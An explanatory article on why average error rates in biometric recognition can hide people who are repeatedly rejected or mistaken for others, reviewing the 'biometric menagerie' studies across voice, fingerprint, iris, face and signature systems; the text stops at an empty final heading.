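# Average accuracy and the people a recognition system repeatedly fails or mistakes for someone else

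## What errors does a biometric system make, and what does an average error rate leave out?

Biometric recognition means identifying people by traits of their bodies or behaviour, such as a face, a fingerprint, an iris or a voice. Phones use it to unlock, border agencies use it to check travellers against their passports, and police forces use it to look for suspects. Every such system makes mistakes, which suppliers and testers usually report as an average rate over thousands or millions of comparisons. For good modern systems, that rate is very low.

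Very different situations can produce the same average error rate. If a system wrongly rejects 1% of attempts, everybody may have to try again once in a while, or one person in a hundred may always be rejected.

### From two samples to a decision

A biometric system works on samples, each of which is a single photograph, recording or finger scan. When a person enrols, software reduces the sample to a template, a compact set of numbers meant to capture what is distinctive about that person. In current face recognition, a neural network does this. When the person comes back, the system makes a template from a new sample, and a program called a matcher compares the two templates and produces a similarity score. If the score is at or above a set threshold, the system counts it as a match.

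The score has meaning only for the matcher that produced it. Some developers' scores run from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 and others from 300 to 10,000, according to *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs public tests of face recognition software. None of these scores is the probability of a match. In *Face Recognition*, a talk about NIST's tests, Grother (2026) used two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision scored the pair at 0.4118, a strong match. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave the same pair a higher score, 0.562, but this was a failed match.

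So the decision depends on the threshold, which the system's owner sets as a matter of policy, often by following the supplier's recommendation. The same threshold then applies to everyone, because a system usually has no way to adjust it for each person.

### Four error rates

In verification, or 1:1 matching, a person claims an identity and the system checks that one claim. Two rates measure its errors. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of the same person that the system wrongly rejects. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons of two different people that it wrongly declares a match.

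Measuring these error rates is simple in principle. For FNMR, a tester collects many pairs of photographs, each showing the same person twice, counts the scores below the threshold and divides by the number of pairs. For FMR, the tester uses pairs of different people and counts the scores at or above the threshold. NIST's guide calls for pairs of similar age, sex and ethnicity. Matchers seldom confuse a young man with an old woman, so a test full of such easy pairs would give a misleadingly low FMR.

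In identification, or 1:N search, the system compares one sample, the probe, against a gallery of N enrolled people, without anyone having to claim an identity. A watchlist is a gallery of people someone is looking for. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that still return someone. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them. The definitions of all four rates follow the international standard for biometric testing, ISO (2021).

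FMR is measured per comparison and FPIR per search. To avoid a false positive, a search must return a low score for every wrong person in the gallery, so an FPIR of 1% is much harder to achieve than an FMR of 1%.

### Why one error goes up when the other goes down

In an example with ten comparisons, five are of the same person and score 0.91, 0.84, 0.77, 0.70 and 0.52, and five are of different people and score 0.61, 0.40, 0.33, 0.21 and 0.08. With the threshold at 0.65, the system accepts no different-person pairs but rejects the same-person pair at 0.52, so the false match rate (FMR) is 0 and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is one in five. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 admits that pair, but also the different-person pair at 0.61. No threshold removes both errors, because a different-person pair scored higher than a same-person pair. A better matcher could separate the two sets of scores,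 whereas moving the threshold only exchanges one error for the other.

Lowering the false match rate (FMR) causes more misses, but how many more varies. *BioBind* (2026), a paper on catching people who enrol twice, reports a test of a face matcher on 98 people whose appearance had changed through facial expression, a turned head or something covering part of the face. At a threshold with an FMR of 1 in 10,000, the matcher missed 1.8% of 3,273 attempts. At 1 in 100,000, it missed 4.6%. Many owners would accept about two and a half times as many misses for a tenth of the false matches.

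Police forces have traditionally configured face searches with no threshold, so each search returns a fixed number of the most similar faces for an officer to review. With good, recent photographs, the miss rate is close to zero. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 100%, because a search for someone who is not in the gallery still returns a full list.

A stricter threshold has another drawback that the error rates don't measure. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), people had more trouble catching false matches that had passed a higher threshold. Raising the threshold leaves fewer false matches, but the two faces in them look more alike.

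### Two systems with the same average

Suppose a thousand people each use a verification system 20 times, and the system wrongly rejects 200 of the 20,000 attempts. Its false non-match rate (FNMR) is 1%. This is a realistic figure. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a trade-press report on NIST's tests, lists an FNMR of 1.08% for one newly submitted face algorithm at a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million.

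In system A everybody fails about 1 time in 100. In system B ten people fail every time, and nobody else ever does. The ten make 200 attempts between them and account for all 200 rejections. For system A, the laws of chance give the expected spread:

| Rejections in 20 attempts | People in system A | People in system B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 818 | 990 |
| 1 | 165 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
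| 20 | 0 | 10 |

A person-level error rate is one individual's error rate over repeated trials. In system A it is 1% for everybody. In system B it is 100% for ten people and zero for the other 990, so the average is also 1%, although nobody has that rate. Errors are concentrated when they fall on fewer people than chance would produce if everyone had the same error rate. With 20 attempts per person, chance would spread 200 rejections over about 182 people, but in system B they all fall on ten.

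The difference between the two systems is clearer when people can retry. Testers distinguish a single attempt from a transaction, which may include several attempts (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002, *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*). If everyone gets three tries and failures in system A are independent of each other, a person in system A fails all three about once in a million transactions. Retries therefore remove nearly all of system A's failures, but the ten people in system B still fail and need another way in.

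Whether a retry helps depends on why the first try failed. Mitretek Systems' *Goats* (2005), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security and NIST, traced such failures to problems in collecting the sample or to intrinsic characteristics of the person. Someone who placed a finger badly can place it correctly on the next try, but worn ridges will still be worn.

A tester who records only one attempt per person cannot tell the two systems apart, because about ten people in a thousand fail with either one and the data don't show whether the same ten would fail again.

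An average error rate may leave some people out entirely. If the camera cannot find a face, or the scanner cannot get a usable print, there is no template and so no comparison to include in the FNMR. The ISO standard has separate rates for these failures, called failure to enrol and failure to acquire. A supplier could therefore quote an excellent FNMR for a system that some people cannot use at all. *BioBind* avoided this problem by counting a failed face detection as a miss.

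Real systems presumably lie somewhere between A and B. *Nine Years of Pediatric Iris Recognition* (2025) used a statistical model to separate differences between children from changes within each child. It attributed about 65% of the variation in matching performance to stable differences between children, and the rest to time and image quality. So the children did not all run the same risk, as they would in system A. This does not by itself show that errors were concentrated, since a child whose scores are always fairly low but above the threshold never fails.

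### The same arithmetic for false matches

A false rejection involves one person, but a false match involves both the person who presents a sample and the person whose template the system wrongly matches to it. Either person can be involved in repeated errors.

Comparing one fresh sample from each of the same thousand people with the templates of the other 999 takes 999,000 comparisons. If 999 of these are matches, the FMR is 0.1%, a loose setting chosen for easy numbers. Each template then has about one false match on average. If the errors fall at random, around 370 templates have no false matches, and hardly any have more than five.

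Now suppose instead that one woman's template accepts samples from all 999 other people, and that there are no other false matches. The FMR is still 0.1%, but any of them can get into her account. The FMR is also 0.1% if the only false matches come from one man whose samples match all 999 other templates, but in that case he can get into everyone's account. Biometrics researchers call the woman a lamb, the man a wolf, the ten people whom system B rejects goats, and ordinary users sheep. These names come from a 1998 NIST study.

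Face recognition systems can mistake identical twins for each other. The *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* (2025) tested matchers on high-quality frontal photographs. At a threshold the researchers thought realistic, one commercial matcher made no false rejections and 24 false acceptances, and they concluded that good software could identify everyone except identical twins. Apple puts the probability of a false match on Face ID at one in a million, but warns that it is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. Identical twins are about 0.7% of the US population, according to figures in Grother's talk, and Apple's one-in-a-million figure does not describe their risk when the other person holding the phone is their twin.

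### Individuals and groups

Whether a system keeps making errors on the same individuals is a separate question from whether its error rate is higher for some groups, such as women or people born in a certain region. NIST calls a difference in error rate between demographic groups at the same threshold a demographic differential. Answering either question settles very little about the other. This is easiest to see if the thousand people are 500 women and 500 men.

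If the ten people whom system B always rejects are five women and five men, its false non-match rate (FNMR) is 1% for each group. Comparing the groups then shows no difference, even though those ten people still cannot get in.

In a third system, C, every woman fails 1.8% of the time and every man 0.2%. Women collect 180 rejections and men 20, so the overall FNMR is again 1%. Women fail nine times as often as men, which is a large differential, but the system locks nobody out. Given three independent tries, a woman fails all three about six times in a million. Unequal risks always concentrate rejections to some degree, but here the effect is slight. About 172 people are rejected at least once, against 182 in system A, and no individual's record would look alarming.

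Finally, if the ten people in system B are all women, the rate is 2% for women and zero for men. But 490 of the 500 women never fail, so the 2% is not a risk that women in general share. A group rate is itself an average, and it can mislead in the same way as the overall rate.

| System | FNMR, women | FNMR, men | People with any rejection | People always rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1% | about 182 | 0 |
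| B, five women and five men | 1% | 1% | 10 | 10 |
| B, ten women | 2% | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| C | 1.8% | 0.2% | about 172 | 0 |

The overall FNMR is 1% in every row.

Comparing groups and finding individuals who repeatedly fail also require different data. To compare groups, a tester needs a great many people with group labels, but only one or two samples from each. NIST's demographic test of 1:N search uses 858,098 probe images of 654,431 people, or about 1.3 per person, which is ample for comparing groups but nearly useless for finding someone who fails every time. The test in *BioBind* had only 98 people but about 33 attempts from each, so counting errors by person would reveal persistent failures. The published 1.8% miss rate amounts to about 59 misses, and it would be the same whether they came from two people or fifty.

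## How was it first shown that a few people cause a large share of the errors?

The names goat, lamb and wolf come from speaker recognition, which means telling people apart by their voices. Engineers in that field had long believed that their systems worked well for most speakers, whom they called sheep, and badly for some, whom they called goats. Hardly anyone had studied the difference systematically. In 1998 Doddington, Liggett and colleagues did so in *SHEEP, GOATS, LAMBS and WOLVES*, using recordings from that year's NIST speaker recognition evaluation.

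Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had tried several random selections of speakers from NIST's 1997 evaluation, holding the miss rate fixed. The false match rate (FMR) changed by a factor of nine depending on who was selected, which gave reason to distrust averages.

### Four kinds of speaker

In a voice system, the template is a statistical model of the characteristic sounds of a person's voice, as Reynolds describes in *Automatic Speaker Recognition Using Gaussian Mixture Speaker Models*. Doddington and colleagues sorted speakers by how such a system treats them. Sheep are the default and make up most of the population. Goats account for a disproportionate share of the misses, so they matter most at an entrance that has to let in every legitimate user. Lambs are easy to impersonate and wolves are good at impersonating others, so an attacker could exploit both. Anyone who identified the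 lambs, by trial and error or from some observable trait, would know whose accounts to try, and anyone who identified the wolves could recruit them. Later researchers added more animals and looked for them in other biometrics.

The vocabulary was new and could be confusing. *Speaker Recognition* (Campbell, 1997), a review that the 1998 study cites, uses "wolf" for the impostor but "sheep" for the victim, whose template wrongly accepts the wolf.

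### Which recordings the study used

*The 1998 Speaker Recognition Evaluation Plan* (NIST, 1998) set out a test with about 250 women and 250 men, recorded in telephone conversations. Twelve research sites took part. Their systems had to decide whether a given person was speaking in a given speech segment.

The score depends on more than the speaker's voice. Telephones at the time had either an electret or a carbon-button microphone, and a matcher does worse when someone enrols on one kind and calls on the other. *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Doddington, Przybocki and colleagues, 2000) lists handset type, noise, pitch, segment length and the speaker's sex among the factors that affected the results. Any of these could make some speakers look worse than others even if their voices were equally easy to recognise.

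Doddington and colleagues discarded most of the data. They kept only female speakers enrolled with speech from two calls, and only 30-second test segments, the longest of the evaluation's three lengths. They used only recordings that software guessed, from the sound, were made with an electret microphone. The test calls also had to come from a different phone number than the enrolment calls. Impostors nearly always call from a different number than their target, so if the true speakers had used their enrolment phones, the matcher could have scored well by recognising the phone. NIST's plan describes such a test as unfair.

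This left 535 same-speaker comparisons from 154 women, and 4,763 comparisons between different women. The second number was small because the evaluation had compared each segment with only ten templates. The researchers needed many more different-speaker comparisons to look for lambs and wolves, so MIT Lincoln Laboratory reran its system, comparing every segment with every template. That produced 399,462 different-speaker comparisons involving 240 women. The main results therefore come from one matcher, although the researchers expected them to hold more widely because most other sites used a similar one.

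### Does the score depend on who is speaking?

The researchers tested scores rather than errors. For each animal they stated a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is nothing to find, and checked whether the data were compatible with it. Write f(s | j, k) for the distribution of scores when speaker j's segments meet speaker k's template:

- If there are no goats, f(s | k, k) is the same for every k. Women compared with their own templates all draw their scores from one distribution.
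- If there are no lambs, f(s | j, k) for different speakers does not depend on k, the owner of the template.
- If there are no wolves, f(s | j, k) for different speakers does not depend on j, the woman talking.

The researchers used three statistical tests. One of them, the F-test, compares the variation between speakers' average scores with the variation among each speaker's own scores. If the speaker makes no difference, the ratio of the two, after scaling, is close to 1. A large ratio means the averages differ by more than the variation in each speaker's scores can explain.

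The F-test assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which is not true of every matcher. The Kruskal-Wallis test avoids this assumption by ranking all the scores from lowest to highest and adding up the ranks for each speaker. For three women with three scores each, the nine ranks total 45, so each woman's ranks should add up to about 15 if the women do not differ. A woman whose scores ranked 1, 2 and 4 would total only 7. With nine scores that could still be luck, but more scores make it easier to tell a real difference from luck.

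A high score between two different people can come from the speaker (a wolf) or from the person whose template is matched (a lamb), and the Durbin test separates the two. To find lambs, the test takes one woman's voice and ranks the other women's templates by how high she scores against them. It repeats this for every voice and adds up each template's ranks. A template that ranks high for almost everybody belongs to a lamb. A single wolf cannot distort the result, because all the templates in a ranking are scored against the same voice. To find wolves, the test ranks voices against each template instead. The study had templates and test segments for 219 women, which gave 47,742 ordered pairs, and it averaged several segments into one score per pair.

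| Animal | Scores tested | Tests reported | Speakers | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goat | Her segments against her own template | F, Kruskal-Wallis | 39 | Rejected at 0.01 |
| Lamb | Other women's segments against her template | F, Kruskal-Wallis; Durbin | 221; 219 | Rejected at 0.01 |
| Wolf | Her segments against other women's templates | Durbin | 219 | Rejected at 0.01 |

Rejection at the 0.01 level means that, if speakers did not differ, results this extreme would occur less than once in a hundred such tests. The goat test included only 39 women because the researchers required at least five test segments from each.

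They also plotted each woman's average score against her own template, with limits that should contain 95% of the points if all the women were alike. More than 5% of the points fell outside. They suggested treating the women below the lower limit as goats, but this is an imprecise way to label individuals, because about one woman in forty, or roughly four of the 154, would fall below the limit even if there were no real differences.

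The lambs were less distinct. An impostor scored very high against one template, but the plot showed no separate group of vulnerable templates. The rankings of lambs and wolves were mildly correlated, at about 0.26, so a woman whose template accepted other voices was slightly more likely to be accepted as someone else. Among the 39 women in the goat test, being a goat had no apparent connection with being a lamb or a wolf.

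### Three quarters of how many misses?

After establishing that speakers differ, the researchers chose a threshold at which the miss rate was 1% and the FMR was 10%. They then ranked the 39 women from most to least goat-like and counted misses. The most goat-like 25% of the women accounted for 75% of the misses.

That figure is striking, but it comes from only a few misses. A 1% miss rate over 535 comparisons gives about five misses. The other 115 women made at least one comparison each, so the 39 made at most 420. At the same rate, that gives about four misses, and three quarters of four is three.

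The study does not meet a rule that Doddington himself proposed. Mansfield and Wayman credit him with the "Rule of 30", by which a tester needs at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. To be within 50%, the tester needs 11 errors. At a miss rate of 1%, 30 misses would take 3,000 comparisons. The rule also assumes that the comparisons are independent, and those that use several recordings of the same woman are not. The international testing standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), cites the 1998 study on this point. Because people differ, part of the uncertainty in a miss rate shrinks only when the tester recruits more people.

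Errors also look concentrated when each person makes only a few attempts, even if everyone has the same risk. In the earlier example of system A, where everyone made 20 attempts at a 1% risk of error, about 18% of the people accounted for all the errors, although nobody was a goat. With five attempts each, the share would fall to about 5%. It would then be true that "5% of users cause 100% of failures", even though those users were no more likely to fail than anyone else.

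The 1998 figure has a further problem, because the ranking and the misses appear to come from the same scores. A miss is a very low score, which pushes its speaker towards the goat end of the ranking. If each of the 39 women had five segments and her identity made no difference, the quarter of women with the lowest average ranks would still collect about 53% of the misses, or about 44% with ten segments each. With only four misses to distribute, chance alone would put three or more in that group between a quarter and a third of the time. Doddington and colleagues could have avoided this by ranking the women on half of their recordings and counting misses on the other half, though with so few misses the result would have been very noisy.

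The study does not show that goats matter more than lambs and wolves, although the researchers thought it appeared to. An FMR of 10% on 399,462 comparisons gives about 40,000 false matches. That many errors spread over a couple of hundred people will look fairly even unless the people really differ, whereas four errors will look uneven even if they don't.

The tests on scores are much stronger evidence. The goat tests used at least 195 scores, five or more for each of 39 women, and counted every score whether or not it fell below the threshold. They support the claim that some women reliably score lower against their own templates than others do. They do not show what share of the errors those women account for, because a low score is not always a miss.

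Campbell's review describes an earlier case of the same difficulty. In a test with 186 speakers and 9,300 simulated impostor attempts, one system made 19 false acceptances, which Campbell said occurred in a very narrow portion of the population. But 19 errors can involve at most 19 victims, about 10% of the speakers, and we would expect about 18 victims if everyone had run the same risk. A better clue that the risk was unequal is that one man passed as three different women. With equal risk, someone would have managed three false acceptances in only about 3% of such tests.

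### The speaker, the telephone or the recording

Doddington and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that all speakers are alike, but this does not prove that speakers come in distinct types, which they thought quite unlikely. They expected "a continuum of goatish, lambish and wolfish characteristics". On that view, calling a speaker a goat is like calling a person tall, because the differences are real but the cutoff is a convention. The plot for lambs shows no separate group, which fits a continuum better than distinct types.

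They also conceded that the differences might not come from the speakers. Restricting the data to electret microphones removed the largest known difference between phones, but electret phones are not all the same, and a woman who always called from a poor line would have low scores for reasons unrelated to her voice. Requiring test calls to come from a different number than the enrolment call reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because she could have made all her test calls from one bad phone.

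Poor enrolment could also explain why someone looks like a goat. Each woman had a single template, so a poor one would have worsened all her scores. *Finding Difficult Speakers in Automatic Speaker Recognition* (Stoll, 2011) describes an experiment on recordings of men from NIST's 2008 evaluation that shows how large this effect can be. With the enrolment recordings that NIST had selected, the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where misses and false matches are equally common) was 12.1%. It fell to 4.1% when the experimenters enrolled each man with whichever of his recordings worked best, and rose to 21.9% with the worst. They picked the best and worst after seeing the results, which exaggerates the gap. But the men were the same throughout, so a person who looks like a goat may only need to enrol again.

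### A larger repeat

Stoll also repeated the 1998 analysis on far more data, with 416 speakers of both sexes and 22,210 same-speaker comparisons from NIST's 2008 evaluation. The speakers talked over telephones and 14 types of microphone, and the matcher corrected for these differences. Stoll again rejected the null hypothesis that there were no goats (p far below 0.001). About 15% of the women and 14% of the men accounted for half of the misses.

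There were at least 2,000 misses, because the matcher's equal error rate was 8.93% and Stoll's threshold was stricter than the one that gives that rate. If every speaker had made the same number of attempts and had the same 9% miss rate, about a third of them would have accounted for half the misses. Stoll's figure is less than half of that. Some of the gap may reflect unequal numbers of recordings, since Stoll counted errors rather than each person's error rate, and a speaker with more recordings had more chances to fail. Even so, with this many misses, the result is better evidence that misses are concentrated than the 75% from 1998.

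The results for lambs and wolves are harder to interpret. Stoll did not reject the hypothesis that all speakers have the same average score against other people, yet 7% of the women accounted for half of the false matches when the errors were counted by template. Both can be true if a few pairs of voices are very alike. A woman's template can give ordinary scores to nearly everyone but repeatedly accept one or two particular people, which barely changes her average. Stoll drew a similar conclusion and went on to look for pairs of speakers who are hard to tell apart, instead of looking for lambs and wolves separately.

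In an older set of telephone recordings from 407 speakers, Stoll found that the same people tended to be both lambs and wolves. The correlation was about 0.60 for women and 0.68 for men, much higher than the 0.26 from 1998. Some correlation is expected because the lamb and wolf averages use the same pairs of speakers with the roles reversed. If two voices are alike, each will score well against the other's template.

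## Does the pattern hold for faces and fingerprints, and are the same people hard for every system?

The 1998 study used voices, which a sore throat or a bad telephone line can change, so its result might not have carried over to faces and fingerprints. In *The Biometric Menagerie*, Yager and Dunstone (2010) looked for problem users in face photographs, 3D face scans, fingerprints, irises, speech and keystroke dynamics (the rhythm of a person's typing).

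Doddington and colleagues used one set of scores to look for goats and another to look for lambs and wolves. Yager and Dunstone sorted people by both sets at once, because someone who scores low against their own template may score either low or high against everyone else's.

### Four more animals

The two researchers' textbook explains the method. Dunstone and Yager (2009), in *Biometric System and Data Analysis*, calculate two averages for each person. One is the person's average score against their own template. The other is their average score in comparisons with other people, whether they supplied the sample or the template, so it no longer separates lambs from wolves. Anyone in the top or bottom quarter of the population on both averages belongs to one of four new types:

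| Type | Average score against own template | Average score against other people | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | Top quarter | Bottom quarter | Few |
| Chameleon | Top quarter | Top quarter | False matches |
| Phantom | Bottom quarter | Bottom quarter | False rejections |
| Worm | Bottom quarter | Top quarter | Both |

Phantoms and chameleons may still be distinctive. Suppose the threshold is 50, a phantom averages 45 against himself and 10 against others, and a chameleon averages 90 against himself and 55 against others. With that threshold, the system often rejects the phantom and often accepts other people as the chameleon. But both have a gap of 35 points between their two averages, so either would be easy to recognise with a suitable threshold of his own.

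Dunstone and Yager considered counting errors instead of averaging scores. But the count depends on the threshold, and in an accurate system most people have no errors. Wittman, Davis and Flynn (2006) had used another measure in *Empirical Studies of the Existence of the Biometric Menagerie*, which looked for the animals in a large set of face images. To find wolves, they took the highest score that each of a person's samples got against anyone else and averaged these scores. Dunstone and Yager objected that a single close relative in the gallery can determine the result.

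Averaging over everyone avoids that problem but can hide repeated mistakes between particular people. Stoll found that a voice template can repeatedly accept the same one or two people while its average stays ordinary. The four new types will therefore miss many look-alikes.

### When is a type more than a label?

Every population has a top and a bottom quarter, so finding a few worms proves nothing. If the two averages are unrelated, about 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of the people will land in each type by chance. Yager and Dunstone test whether a type has significantly more or fewer members than that. For n people, the probability of at least c chameleons is

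P = Σ C(n, i) (1/16)^i (15/16)^(n−i), summed from i = c to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. They reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level if P is below 0.025, and they run the same test in the other direction for suspiciously few. Among 200 people, chance would give 12 or 13 chameleons. It would take at least 21, or at most 5, to count as significant.

The test is a little too cautious because its formula treats the people as independent. Each quarter always contains exactly 50 of the 200 people, so the number of chameleons varies less by chance than the formula assumes, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 instead of 3.4.

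A significant result shows that a person's two averages are related, not that the system makes many errors. Dunstone and Yager point out that a very accurate system can have a population of chameleons while a poor one has only sheep. The types are also relative, so a person in the bottom quarter may still score far above the threshold every time.

### Irises, fingerprints and faces

In *Visualization of Operational Performance in Biometric Systems*, a 2009 talk at a NIST conference, Dunstone showed plots of people's two averages for nine combinations of biometric and algorithm: two algorithms each for fingerprints, face photographs and keystrokes, and one each for speech, irises and 3D faces. According to Dunstone and Yager, goats, lambs and wolves are very common in biometric systems. Their case studies show that the four new types are less regular.

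In an iris system with more than 200 people, only three or four were doves or worms, compared with about 25 expected by chance. There were many phantoms and chameleons instead, so people who scored low against themselves also tended to score low against others. Many of the phantoms had worn glasses when they enrolled.

However, the chameleons in this system were probably in little danger of being impersonated. The plot's scale for average scores against other people runs only from 0.544 to 0.558, while the scale for average scores against one's own template runs from 0.5 to 1.1. Iris recognition may be unusual in this respect. *Searching for Doppelgangers*, a paper on iris matching, notes that the faces of unrelated people can look more alike than two photographs of the same person, whereas the distance between different irises is fairly constant.

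For fingerprints, the researchers ran two algorithms on a dataset from a 2002 competition. Neither produced significantly more or fewer of any of the four types than expected.

Lambs, doves and phantoms were conspicuous in a trial of face recognition with hidden cameras. The lambs, a very small number of people, accounted for a large proportion of the false matches. Some had good enrolment photographs and did not look, to a human, like the people the system confused them with. The doves tended to be large people who walked slowly with their heads up, and the phantoms wore hats or sunglasses, hurried, or looked down. Dunstone and Yager give no counts for this trial, but it suggests that in surveillance the way someone walks past a camera can matter as much as their face.

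So people's scores differ systematically in biometrics other than speech, but this doesn't tell us whether someone who scores badly in one test will do so in the next. Teli, Beveridge and colleagues (2011), in *Biometric zoos*, ask a testable version of this question: is a person who is a goat for algorithm A on data set X also a goat for algorithm B on data set Y? A person may stop being a goat because the algorithm changed or because the images did, so it helps to look at one change at a time.

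### The same samples with a different algorithm

Dunstone and Yager examined how both of their fingerprint algorithms handled two fingers. One algorithm compared minutiae, the points where ridges end or split, and the other compared the overall flow and spacing of the ridges. The first finger was a phantom for both algorithms. Its ridges were clear but unusually far apart, and a standard filtering step created ridges that did not exist.

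The second finger was a dove (one of the best users) for the minutiae algorithm and a chameleon (one of the riskier users) for the other, which relied on overall pattern. Its images were excellent, so it matched itself well with both algorithms. But its ridges formed a right loop, a common pattern, so the pattern-based algorithm also gave it high scores against many other fingers.

The results for the first finger are weaker evidence than they seem that some people are hard for every algorithm. The two algorithms aligned the prints in the same way and differed only in how they calculated the score, so they could easily share a fault.

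Paone and Flynn (2011), in *On the consistency of the biometric menagerie for irises and iris matchers*, ran three algorithms on one set of iris images. A third of the people were weak users for only one algorithm. A quarter had one iris in a weak class and the other in a different class. These two groups contained every potentially weak user in the data, and Paone and Flynn concluded that they could not reliably call any of these people weak.

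That result probably exaggerates the instability, because it compares classes. Someone just inside the bottom quarter for one algorithm and just outside it for another changes class even though their rank has barely changed. But if two algorithms each put a quarter of the people in the bottom group, about one person in sixteen would be in both groups by chance, even if the algorithms had nothing in common. It is more useful to measure how far the overlap exceeds one in sixteen, or how closely people's average scores from the two algorithms are correlated.

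Signatures gave a similar result. In *On Hunting Animals of the Biometric Menagerie for Online Signature*, Houmani and Garcia-Salicetti (2016) tested two matchers on signatures that 100 people had written on a pen tablet. Each person had 25 genuine signatures and 25 forgeries by people who had tried to copy the signature's shape. One matcher compared signatures point by point, and the other compared 40 overall features. The feature matcher produced significantly more worms and lambs, and the point-by-point matcher produced significantly more doves. Houmani and Garcia-Salicetti quote Yager and Dunstone's warning that "a person cannot be labeled an animal independent of a specific algorithm".

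They also grouped writers by Personal Entropy, a measure from their earlier work of how complex and variable a person's signature is. It uses only the person's genuine signatures and no matcher's scores. The groups kept the same relative performance with several matchers and on different databases, and two international competitions later confirmed this with many more matchers. So although an animal label depends on the matcher, some people's signatures seem to be harder for matchers in general.

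### The same person with a new sample

Someone can also look like a goat because of one bad image. The largest test of this used fingerprints from US-VISIT, the programme that recorded foreign visitors' prints at the US border. *The Myth of Goats* (Hicklin, Watson and Ulery, 2005), the Mitretek study mentioned earlier, checked a common claim that about 2% of people have fingerprints too poor to match. That figure came partly from the share of unusable fingerprints in an older immigration database, which later reports had treated as a share of people.

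The researchers took 6,000 people who had each given prints of both index fingers on at least ten occasions in six months. They selected ten sets per person and compared every print with the other nine of the same finger, using two of the more accurate matchers available. They called a comparison "hard" if its score fell below the threshold that gives a false match rate (FMR) of 1%. They called a finger always hard if its best score fell below that threshold, and usually hard if its median score did.

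No one had a finger that was always hard to match. Fewer than 0.05% of the 6,000 people, or at most two, had fingers that were usually hard to match, and fewer than 0.3% had fingers that were hard at least a quarter of the time. For 77% to 81% of the people, depending on the matcher, every comparison passed a threshold with a false match rate of one in a million.

These figures also limit how many of the hard comparisons persistent goats can have caused. For one matcher, 0.65% of the comparisons of right index fingers were hard. People who were hard to match at least a quarter of the time could account for at most about 0.18 percentage points of that, so at least 70% of the hard comparisons came from people whose fingers usually matched without difficulty.

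A single bad scan could produce this pattern. Ten prints of one finger make 45 pairs, and one bad print spoils nine of them, or 20%. In a test with only those ten prints, that finger would have far more errors than average, even though the next scan would probably be fine. But if the bad scan were the enrolled one, the person would fail every time until somebody replaced it.

The people in this test were mostly flight crews and business travellers, who are not the people most likely to have worn fingerprints. Hicklin and colleagues compared them with a random sample of 61,996 visitors and found a very similar spread of scores. This suggests that the test group's average was typical of visitors, but the random sample had only two sets of prints per person, too few to show whether the low scores kept coming from the same people.

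An earlier NIST study, described by Hicklin and colleagues, did find persistent goats. For two of its 100 people, the average score against their own prints was barely distinguishable from the average against strangers' prints. Researchers examined the 30 images from each and found that the ridges had worn away completely. Most people in the study were manual labourers caught crossing the Mexican border. With only 100 people, the true rate of persistent goats in such a population could have been anywhere from nearly zero to 4.7%.

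There is evidence that the image is often responsible for false matches too. Dunstone and Yager cite a 2006 evaluation of three commercial iris products in which researchers found wolves, but only among particular images of a person. They also describe accurate iris systems in which one or two poor enrolment images caused nearly all the false matches. Re-enrolling those people cut the false match rate to about a tenth of its earlier level.

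Image quality also affects whether someone looks like a lamb in face recognition. *Can Facial Uniqueness be Inferred from Impostor Scores?* (2013) examined the idea that a face is distinctive if it gets low scores when compared with other people's faces. With four face recognition systems, those scores shifted when the pose changed or the image was blurred or noisy, so they depended on the photograph as well as the face.

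### The same person months or years later

Petry (2015), in *The stability of the iris as a biometric modality*, followed 60 irises over six visits to a Purdue University laboratory in the spring of 2013. For each visit, Petry plotted every iris by its two average scores, then measured how far its position moved between visits on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (the largest move the observed scores would allow). The median move was about 0.10.

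Some irises kept their type, including one that was a chameleon on all six visits. Another switched between phantom and normal although its scores barely changed, which again shows that a small change in score can change the label near a boundary. A third moved by 0.58 to 0.79 between the first two visits and the last four, and its images suggest that the person had switched to a different kind of contact lens.

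Petry concluded that irises are stable over this period because a Kruskal-Wallis test found no significant difference between pairs of visits (p = 0.599). But the test compared how far irises moved between one pair of visits with how far they moved between another, so it would give the same result if every iris moved a long way each time. The small median move is better evidence of stability, although it comes from one camera, one matcher and people who were mostly young and white. On the last four visits, the matcher made no errors at any threshold tested, so being a chameleon had no practical consequence.

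The best evidence that some goats persist comes from fingerprints collected over seven years. *Biometric quality and its impact on template ageing* (Harvey, 2019) used 879 enrolled fingers and devices from several manufacturers. Harvey set the thresholds so that the overall false non-match rate (FNMR) was 5%, ranked the fingers by their misses across all devices and visits, and defined goats as the worst fingers that together accounted for half of the misses. The worst finger, one person's left index, was also a goat on nine of ten individual devices. All but one of the overall goats were goats on more than one device.

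Each device recorded its own prints, so a single bad scan cannot explain this. The result is somewhat inflated, as the 1998 figure was, because Harvey chose the goats by their totals over all the devices and then looked for them on the same devices. Even so, chance would rarely make any of the 879 fingers a goat on nine devices, unless goats were very common on each.

Harvey's lambs and wolves are less informative. They came from the pairs of fingers that produced half of the false matches at an FMR of 5%, which is far looser than most real systems use. Together, the goats, lambs and wolves made up about two thirds of the fingers, leaving only 302 of 879 as sheep, so these categories do not identify a vulnerable minority.

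Two smaller pieces of evidence suggest that recognition scores over long periods depend on the person. *Fingerprints, forever young?* (2021) followed 20 people's fingerprints for up to 12 years and found no general effect of time on same-person scores, only effects that differed between individuals. The nine-year study of children's irises described earlier also found stable differences between children. Neither study counts how many people fail repeatedly.

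### Are the animals real?

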